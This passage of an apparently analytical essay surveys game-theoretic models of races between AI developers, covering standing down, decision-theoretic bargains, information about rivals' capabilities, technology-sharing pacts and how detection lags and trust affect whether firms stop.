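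Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing, with A slightly behind. A would have a 99 per cent chance of causing disaster if it finished first, and B a 98 per cent chance. If A stands down, B can take its time and reduce the risk to about 1 per cent. If disaster is worth 0 to A, its own success 1, and B's success *b*, then standing down is worth 0.99*b* to A, while racing on and winning is worth only 0.01. A should therefore stand down if *b* is more than about 0.01, even if it were sure to finish first.

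In practice A might not finish first. The next table shows how highly A must value B's success, as a share of the value it places on its own, for standing down to be better, assuming that A has an even chance of finishing first if it races on. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a less reckless race.

| What B does after A stands down | Risks of 99% and 98% | Risks of 20% and 19% |
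|---|---|---|
| Slows, cutting the risk to 1% | 0.5% | 68% |
| Carries on as before | 50% | 99% |

In the desperate race, A loses little if B fails to slow down, because racing on was nearly hopeless anyway. If A values B's success a tenth as much as its own, A needs to be only about 4 per cent sure that B will slow. In the milder race, even if A values B's success 80 per cent as much as its own, it needs to be 53 per cent sure. So the argument is strong where both sides already expect disaster, but fairly weak at the levels of risk that Altman and Hubinger discuss. It fails for a leader who would prefer disaster to the other side's victory.

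It also requires *common knowledge*, which means that both sides know the relevant facts, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. These facts include both levels of risk, who is ahead and how each side values the other's success. B must also know that A has really stopped, since A could announce that it was standing down and then secretly try to overtake B. In the desperate race, A needs hardly any assurance about B, but B still needs to monitor A. A can help by admitting observers or giving up some of its chips, which would be a serious setback for a developer that was pretending to drop out but only a minor one for a developer that really had.

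Another difficulty is that each side would prefer the other to stand down. Game theorists call this situation *chicken*, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. When a race is close and neither side is sure who is behind, both may wait too long to stand down.

OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

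A rival could not safely have relied on OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI would itself judge whether the other project was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to success, and the details were to be worked out case by case. The promise also depends on how close the rival is to AGI, while in the calculation above the case for standing down depends on how dangerous the race has become.

The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the newer statement that Altman published in April. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) describes OpenAI as less concerned with AGI than it was almost a decade ago. The Charter was still on the company's website in June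 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. Altman commits to being transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but doesn't mention the promise. A rival that had planned around it would now have to guess whether it still applies, at just the stage of the race for which OpenAI wrote it.

### Reasoning alike

The most ambitious argument relies on *logical decision theory*, a family of theories about how to choose when others may be reasoning in the same way. A decision-maker following such a theory considers what would happen if its method of reasoning produced a given choice everywhere that method is used, whereas on the usual view it should consider what its own act will cause. Choices made by the same method can match without affecting each other, just as two identical calculators given the same sum will show the same answer.

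This can change the result of a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first table of the opening section, two developers certain to choose alike would each get 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so both would hold back. Holding back can be the better choice even if they aren't exact copies. If B would match A's choice with probability *r*, whatever A chose, holding back is worth 3*r* to A and racing is worth 4 − 3*r*, so A should hold back when *r* is above two thirds.

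The words "whichever choice A made" matter because two executives who are both almost certain to race will nearly always make the same choice, but that gives neither of them a reason to stop. A has a reason to hold back because the reasoning that led A to that choice would probably lead B to hold back too.

The proposal for AI developers adds a bargain to this. Each slows down now. If it later wins with a superintelligent AI that does what it is told, it instructs the AI to serve a mixture of both developers' values, weighted by how likely each was to win. The loser's share also depends on how likely it is that the loser would have done the same. The argument for following this procedure is:

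1. A developer that loses gets a share of the future only if the winner's AI concludes that it would have shared too.
2. Nobody can fool a superintelligent AI about this.
3. Slowing down makes disaster less likely, so there is more to share.

Conclusion: each developer does best to slow down and sincerely intend to share, without checking on the other during the race.

A small numerical model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a future that serves only one developer's values is worth 1 to that developer. If both developers speed up, disaster is certain and each gets 0; otherwise there is no disaster. If only one speeds up, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and whichever developer wins keeps everything. If both slow down, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner shares equally with the other.

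| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **A speeds up** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

If A slows down, B gets 0.8 by speeding up and 0.5 by keeping the bargain. The threat of getting nothing from A's AI doesn't deter B, because A would win only a fifth of the time. The bargain therefore depends on a link between the two sides' reasoning. If B expects that, whichever choice B makes, A will make the same one with probability *r*, slowing down is better for B when *r* is above about 55 per cent.

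Without that link, the game is chicken. A might insist on speeding up and expect B to settle for 0.2, since that is better than 0. B might do the same to A, and if neither gives way, both get 0. Two followers of logical decision theory could also both get 0 if they disagreed about which bargain is fair, so each needs to know which bargain the other would insist on as well as which theory the other follows.

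Overconfidence is a problem here too. A developer that is sure its AI will be safe at any speed doesn't expect the payoffs of zero in the table. If it expects a payoff of 0.5 from an even contest when both speed up, it does better by speeding up whatever its rival does.

A harder problem is how either side could know that the other reasons in the required way, since anyone can claim to follow logical decision theory. Under the proposal, the winner's AI would find this out after the race. That would be a form of verification, but it works only if the AI is under control and the winner honours the result. By then the winner would have nothing to gain from sharing, and nobody could make it share.

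The people who made the promise may not be in charge by then either. A board can replace a chief executive, and a government can take over a project. When A decides whether to slow down, it has to predict the actions of whoever will control B's AI at the end of the race, and that person may never have made any such promise.

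## Models of knowing how capable a rival is

A developer can rarely be sure what its rival believes or who will control the rival's AI at the end of a race, but it can more easily find out how good the rival's technology is. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), an AI race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This differs from what might be expected of a race driven by fear, which such knowledge could calm. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

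### A race that any lead wins

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The *enmity*, *e*, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners affects who wins much more when µ is 1 than when µ is 10.

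Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with *e* at 1 and µ at 2. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If A then lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/2. Winning is worth *s*, so A gains *sx*/2. But A also becomes *x* less likely to succeed in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses *x*/2. Since *s* is never above 1, A never benefits from the cut. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and there is no disaster.

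Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the other's. If B sets its safety at half its capability, B's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A then wins with probability *c* − *s*, and its chance of both winning and succeeding is *s*(*c* − *s*). This is highest when *s* is half of *c*, so A does best by following the same rule. A weak team takes fewer precautions because it is probably behind. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

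When each team knows both capabilities, the chance of disaster depends on the gap between them. Suppose A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.5. If A took full precautions, its score would be 0.6, and B could win with its safety just under 0.9. A would have to cut safety to stay ahead, B could then cut further, and so on. A is secure only once its safety falls to 0.1. Its score is then 1.5, so B could only tie, and only by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster at that point is 90 per cent. If A had known only its own capability, it would have set its safety at 0.8, for a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If B's capability were 0.5, however, A would know it could take full precautions and still win. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster averages 42 per cent.

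The table gives the general formulas, where Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams and *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0, once µ reaches *en* |
| Only its own | *c*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ), once µ reaches *k* |
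| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), once µ reaches *e* |

For particular races, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only its own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
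| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first race, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's adds only about 8 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues argued that complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research at the time, when nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. It poorly describes companies that sell their models and can test each other's. For them, the last two columns are the useful comparison.

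Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on the race. When µ is 10, openness is much more dangerous, because teams that know only their own capability take serious risks only if they are weak, and both are unlikely to be weak. Teams that know each other's capability take risks whenever they are close in capability, however strong they are. But in the third race, where enmity is lower and cutting corners counts for more, openness is safer. The fourth race suggests that the number of competitors can matter more than what they know. Going from two teams to five raises the danger by at least 25 points in every column, while telling five teams about each other's capability changes it by less than one point.

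### If luck can decide the winner

Much of this follows from the model's assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. A team that is just behind can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a little safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, calls this jump in the payoffs a cliff and argues that it is unrealistic, because the team that puts less into capability may get lucky and finish first.

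The post shows that, without the cliff, a developer gains by moving resources from safety to capability only if the percentage fall in the chance that its own AI is safe, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it would lose if its rival won instead. Suppose a cut to safety raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, a rise of 2 per cent, and lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 80 to 78 per cent, a fall of 2.5 per cent. The ratio is 1.25. The share of value lost can't exceed 1, so the cut is a mistake even if the developer considers its rival's success worthless.

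This also suggests why ignorance helped in the original model. A team that knows its rival's capability can work out exactly how much safety it has to cut to win. Without that knowledge, a small cut improves its chances only slightly. A commenter on the post concluded that more information is probably not a problem in practice, because nobody is certain who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value.

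Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tested the point formally in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They kept the capabilities, safety levels and enmity but replaced certain victory with a *contest function*, which turns a lead into a probability of winning. If a state's score is ahead by *L*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 4 and a 99 per cent chance when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the original model returns.

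If two states know they are exactly level and enmity is 1, lowering safety *s* by a small amount *x* raises a state's chance of winning by *mx*/4, a gain worth *smx*/4. The state also loses *x*/2 on average, because it would have won half the time anyway and each of those wins is now worth *x* less. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 2/*m*. The states therefore take full precautions if *m* is 2 or less, half precautions if *m* is 4 and one fifth if *m* is 10. In the original model they would take none.

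Working through the same choice for unequal states gives these chances of disaster when both capabilities are known.

| Gap in capability | Any lead wins | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes a close race safer because a small edge adds less to a developer's chance of winning, but it makes a lopsided race more dangerous because a trailing developer that has cut its precautions sometimes wins.

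Revealing capabilities therefore makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut precautions to gain an edge if they discover they are close. The temptation to cut precautions weakens quickly as *m* falls. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because much of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind and cut corners. In the paper's main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, open capabilities are safer than private ones when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, as in the original model.

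Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect a race to be less decisive (a low *m*) when developers are still searching for an idea that works, and more decisive when they are improving a known technology and can predict the results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important findings on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the original model would predict. That is some evidence that *m* was modest for the AI race at the time. It may have risen since, if developers now have a clearer idea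 of what will make their models better.

The paper's historical cases give only loose support to the model. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had learned that it was ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper suggests that credible information might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth. Its example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the launch, when the two countries were visibly close. Both cases provide good evidence of what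 states believed about each other's capability, but much less evidence of whether they took fewer precautions as a result.

A close race isn't necessarily more dangerous than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can use their most powerful version at once, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to win by taking the risk, it uses its best technology before it knows how to do so safely. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can compete just as well with a version it understands. Knowing that a rival is close could therefore be reassuring if the alternative is a desperate rival slightly further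 behind. Making the technology safer can also increase the danger in this model, by tempting states to use a powerful version they would otherwise have left alone. This is less likely when enmity is high, since the states may already be using that version.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side chooses once, so it can use what it knows about a rival's capability only to decide how many corners to cut. In a race that lasts for years, the two sides can also use that knowledge to make a bargain and to respond if one of them breaks it. Stafford and Trager work out such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons.

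Two states can each pay for research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, which brings its owner an immediate benefit, or an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might also produce "transformative AI". The first state to develop it gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps its most advanced knowledge and is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a stream of useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. The pact is self-enforcing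 as long as both sides prefer it to the race.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a pact depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. When they are less valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind will agree to a pact or give up.

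Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In the same example, the developer that loses the race is 4 units worse off in every later period. If it were only 1 unit worse off, no gap would make the pact possible, because the leader would have too little to fear from an upset to share anything. This is the reverse of the LessWrong model, in which a greater fear of losing always raised the assurance a developer needed. The results differ because here the leader's fear gives it a reason to share in return for the laggard's restraint.

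Paying a laggard cash to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it succeeds. A laggard that takes cash and does no research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will return to the race before then. The leader will therefore stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails at every earlier stage. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep sharing.

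Stafford and Trager also examine what happens when one side can cheat unseen. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact still holds in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do great harm. The laggard then stands to lose more from secret research than it gains from the chance of winning. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. This also works in some cases, though the pact may collapse if an honest leader has a run of bad luck and has nothing left to share. These are examples of restraint with little or no monitoring of one side, but in each the other side is still monitored, and both sides know how large the gap was at the start.

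Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that could nearly build a bomb insisted on that access, and the United States and the Soviet Union added it to their draft. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The treaty is good evidence that states will trade one technology for another, but not that they will do so without verification, because the countries that gave up weapons also accepted inspections.

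Although Armstrong and his co-authors treat knowledge of a rival's progress as a hazard, it can also help sustain an agreement by making it easier to punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that could choose to advance no faster than safety research allows. If a firm's internal models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to the slower pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators.

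### Capability is not safety practice

In Armstrong's model and that of Emery-Xu and his co-authors, only information about capability varies. No team can see another's precautions before choosing its own, and all teams agree on how likely a given level of safety is to end in disaster. So neither model shows that it is harmful to know about a rival's safety work or its assessment of the risk, although people sometimes cite the finding that information makes races more dangerous as if it covered everything rivals might tell each other.

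A small change to the original model suggests the reverse. A is again at 1.6 and B at 1.5, but B now fixes its safety at 1 in a way that A can see and B cannot undo. B's score is then 0.5, so A can take full precautions, score 0.6 and win. The chance of disaster falls from 90 per cent to zero. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the change benefits both teams. A's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 1. B still loses the race, but its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because A's AI is now safe.

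If A, the leader, fixed its safety at 1 first, B would cut its precautions just enough to overtake. The chance of disaster would be about 10 per cent, far below 90 per cent, but A would lose, so it has little reason to do this. The result also depends on B being unable to change course. If B only showed A its current safety plan and A responded by taking full precautions, B could lower its safety to just under 0.9 and win.

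In practice, a developer may find it hard to reveal its safety work without revealing its capability. Rivals can learn from a warning about a dangerous model how far its maker has got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses this problem. Evidence that a laboratory tests every model for a month before release would reveal much less than the test results, but a rival would still need some way of knowing that the laboratory hadn't secretly dropped the practice.

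## Models of seeing whether a rival has stopped

A firm can know how capable a rival is without knowing whether it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, the Fudenberg and Koh model from the opening section, examines two firms that can each learn whether the other has stopped but have no treaty and no court to enforce one. Each firm can only continue or stop, and watch whether the other stops.

The firms start level and advance at the same speed. A firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and the danger depends only on the *frontier*, meaning the more advanced of the two technologies. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using what already exists, so it lasts until both firms have stopped. A firm that stops can never restart. It keeps earning from what it has built, though a rival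 that carries on will erode those earnings.

### If each firm sees the other at once

Suppose A's rival has already stopped. By going on a little longer, A raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them altogether. A should stop when the *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time, reaches the rate at which progress is raising its profits.

This rule gives two stopping points. The *floor* is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, leaving the firm effectively a monopolist. The *ceiling*, written τᴿ, is where a firm would stop if its rival had permanently stopped level with it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier ends up between the two in every equilibrium, provided that each firm immediately sees when the other stops and that both firms' rationality is common knowledge.

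Neither firm passes the ceiling. If both have reached it and are still advancing, A knows that B will stop if A does. The best A could hope for by continuing is that B stops while A pulls ahead, and at the ceiling even that isn't worth the danger. A therefore stops, and B reasons the same way. The floor holds because the last firm to stop always has a rival that is level or behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

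In their main example, a firm with technology *x* and a rival at *y* earns exp(β*x*) multiplied by its share of the market, which is

exp(γ*x*) / (exp(γ*x*) + exp(γ*y*)).

Here β measures how much progress is worth in itself, and γ how strongly the market favours the leader. When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at the rate κ. Setting the two equal gives the ceiling:

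τᴿ = (1/κ) ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀).

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5. For the floor, β + γ/(exp(γ*t*) + 1) replaces β + γ/2, because the rival is still at zero when the firm has reached *t*. The floor is about 1.9.

If the firms could make a binding commitment to stop together, they would choose a third point. When they advance in step, their shares stay at one half, so progress raises each firm's profit only at the rate β. They would agree to stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3, which happens at about 1.0. The table also gives the chance of a disaster before the firms reach each point.

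| Stopping point | Level of technology | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

With these numbers, perfect monitoring stops the race without any enforcement, but only at the ceiling, which the firms will probably not survive to reach. At 1.0 both firms would like to stop together, but if A stopped alone, B would see it and carry on to about 2.3, cutting A's market share from 50 to about 21 per cent. Below the ceiling, a firm wants to carry on if its rival stops, as in a prisoner's dilemma. From the ceiling on, it wants to stop if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt, and monitoring works only at that stage.

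How much the lack of enforcement matters depends on γ, which measures how strongly the market favours the leader. When γ is 0, all three stopping points coincide at 1.0. As γ rises, so does the ceiling. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate, once γ is above about 1.8, one firm drops out early and the other continues alone, stopping short of the ceiling. A greater hazard lowers both the floor and the ceiling, and if the hazard rate started at 0.8, both firms would stop immediately.

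A bigger market can also lead firms to stop sooner. In another of their examples, better technology lowers a firm's production costs, but firms in a larger market already earn a lot, so each further saving adds proportionally less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found large markets more worrying, because beyond a critical size firms race for AGI even at a negative expected value. The results may differ because of whether developers already have profits to lose or would earn nearly all their money only by reaching AGI.

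### If the news is late

In practice, a firm would learn that its rival had stopped only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh model this detection lag as random, with an average of 1/ω. The news is always true, but the firm doesn't learn from it when its rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet.

If A stops first, its profits now shrink and the danger continues, because B keeps advancing until it finds out that A has stopped. A simpler example, in which the ceiling is at zero and both firms should stop immediately, shows how much this matters. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent a year. The hazard rate is 1 per year, so a race that nobody stops lasts a year on average before disaster. Firms discount future profits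 at 10 per cent a year.

If both firms stop now, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race until disaster, each can expect 1.18 years' worth. A firm that stops while its rival never does can expect 0.74 years' worth. The next table gives the value of stopping first, when the rival will stop as soon as it learns that the firm has stopped, and of stopping second, when the rival has just stopped and the firm continues until it finds out.

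| Average lag | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 years | 8.90 | 9.53 |
| 0.01 years | 9.88 | 9.95 |

At an average lag of 15 years, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing until disaster. If the lag is any longer, neither firm gains by stopping alone, and endless racing is an equilibrium. In general the critical lag is

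(*h* − *g* + *b*) / (*rg*),

where *h* is the hazard rate, *g* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *r* the discount rate.

Fifteen years is a long lag when disaster is expected in one. The news would have only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching B in time, but A loses so little by giving up a doomed race that this is enough reason to stop. A less patient firm would need much faster news. At a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, the critical lag would be 18 months. A smaller danger also shortens the lag, from 15 years to 7 if the hazard rate is 0.6.

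Even when the lag is longer than this, the firms don't have to race. If each is certain that the other will stop on an agreed date, each does best to stop then too, even without seeing the other stop. But with the longer lag, if each expects the other to race forever, each does best to keep racing as well.

When the lag is shorter than the critical value, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would still rather stop second, as the table shows. The result is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides lose by continuing and each hopes the other will give up first. Both firms may continue past the ceiling for a while, and after one stops, the other continues until it finds out.

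This contest is short when news arrives quickly. With an average lag of 0.1 years, going second is worth only 0.63 more than going first, while each year of joint delay lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so even a firm sure of winning the contest wouldn't wait much more than a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, in any equilibrium the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the lag.

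Their proof gives a looser guarantee than that might suggest. With the numbers used here, it limits the average overshoot only if the average lag is below about 20 days. At a lag of just under four days (a hundredth of a year), the limit is about two months, which could still mean a 16 per cent chance of disaster. The true overshoot may be much smaller. For lags between 20 days and 15 years, the firms are certain to stop eventually if they survive that long, but the proof sets no limit on how long they take.

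A firm that plans to stop has good reason to want its rival to notice quickly. Cutting the average lag before the rival notices from a year to a tenth of a year raises the value of stopping first from 4.68 to 8.90, so the firm might pay for inspectors itself or invite its rival in. Fudenberg and Koh treat the lag as fixed, but if the firm that stops can shorten it, firms could voluntarily adopt some of the monitoring that a treaty would otherwise have to impose.

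### If the rival might never stop

So far each firm has known that the other is rational and would stop if it saw the right moment. Now suppose the rival might never stop, whatever happens. Let *p* be a firm's confidence that its rival isn't like this, which Fudenberg and Koh called "trust" in the July version of their paper and "perceived rationality" in the August version. This confidence is not quite the same as assurance, because a rival that is willing to stop may still be waiting for the other firm to stop first.

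If two firms are willing to stop, one could stop first and hope that the other follows, or both could stop on an agreed date. How much trust each option requires depends on the lag before a firm can see whether its rival has stopped.

For the firms in the last example, with an average lag of a year, A gets 1.18 from an endless race. If A stops first, it gets 4.68 if B is willing to follow and 0.74 if B never stops. The possible gain is 3.50 and the possible loss is 0.44, so stopping first beats endless racing when *p*, the probability that B is willing to follow, is above about 11 per cent.

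If A and B agree on a date to stop, A is tempted to continue past it until it hears that B has actually stopped. If B is willing, A gets 10 by keeping to the date and 6.88 by waiting to check. If B never stops, A is again 0.44 worse off keeping to the date than waiting. A therefore keeps to the date only if *p*, the probability that B is willing, is above about 12 per cent.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes stopping first safer, because the rival responds sooner. But it also shortens the time a firm spends in danger if it waits to check, which undermines the agreed date for stopping. If both firms wait to check, neither stops.

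| Average lag | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to rule out endless racing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 years | 48% | 5% |

Trust is *low* when it is below both figures in a row, and every equilibrium is then an endless race. The first two rows also have an *intermediate* region between the figures, where the firms may stop together or race for ever, depending on what they expect of each other. This region disappears with lags of a year or less. Trust is *high* when it is above the last figure. Endless racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would do better to stop first.

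A modest improvement in monitoring can be worse than none. Suppose each firm's trust is just over 8 per cent. If the average lag is longer than about two years and four months, the firms can stop on an agreed date, although they may also race. If better monitoring cuts the lag to a year, the agreed date no longer works, stopping first is still too risky, and the firms are certain to race until disaster. High trust begins only when the lag falls below about seven months.

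This suggests that when monitoring is fast and trust is limited, an agreement should specify who stops first. A common stopping date is better suited to rivals that trust each other or that would lose a lot by waiting to check whether the other has stopped.

Neither faster news nor greater trust can fully replace the other. If trust is below about 5 per cent, the firms race endlessly in every equilibrium of this example, even with instant news. If the lag is longer than 15 years, endless racing is possible even with complete trust, though the firms may still stop on an agreed date.

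High trust doesn't guarantee a stop either, because each firm may still wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race for ever. The limit is the square of a ratio, the odds at which high trust begins divided by the actual odds that a rival is willing. With a lag of a year, high trust begins at odds of about 0.12. If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is willing, the actual odds are 1, and the chance of an endless race is at most 1.5 per cent. If each firm puts the chance that the other is willing at 8 per cent and the lag is 0.1 years, the chance of an endless race could be as high as 42 per cent.

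Trust of 10 or 20 per cent can be enough for a willing firm to stop, because a firm in a nearly hopeless race loses little if it stops and its rival does not. But stopping helps only if the rival really is willing too, so trust this low is not enough for safety. If each firm has an even chance of being willing, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one never stops, and then disaster is certain. For a 90 per cent chance that both are willing, each must be about 95 per cent likely to be.

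Developers also need more trust when the danger is lower, as they did in the one-shot stag hunt. With a six-month lag, lowering the hazard rate from 1 to 0.6 raises the trust needed to rule out endless racing from 8 to 19 per cent, and the trust needed for an agreed date from 18 to 72 per cent.

### Loosening the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh defend their assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be so costly that a firm that stops cannot return within the period that matters. That may be true of a laboratory that closes, but one that pauses still has its staff and chips. OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026, for example, was only temporary.

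If firms can restart, they have to keep watching each other, because news that a rival has stopped goes out of date. But the option to restart might also deter a rival from carrying on, much as the threat of renewed racing supports a slower pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Without that option, a firm in the model that stops at 1.0 can do nothing when its rival carries on, which is why the race continues to 3.5. With quick enough monitoring, reversible pauses might therefore begin earlier than irreversible ones, though they would probably be less stable. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work.

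When monitoring is perfect, the number of firms matters less than it might seem. The last firm still racing would stop at the ceiling, so the second-to-last knows that its own stop will end the race, and the same reasoning extends back to the first firm. But the results on late news and trust cover only two firms, and the danger remains if even one firm never stops. If six firms are each 95 per cent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all six are willing is about 74 per cent. Having more firms may also make the race itself more dangerous, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

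More worrying is the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rate stay where it was when the last firm stopped. Stopping then only prevents the danger from growing. The ceiling becomes the point where the rate at which progress raises profits, for firms that are level, falls to

λ′ / (*r* + λ),

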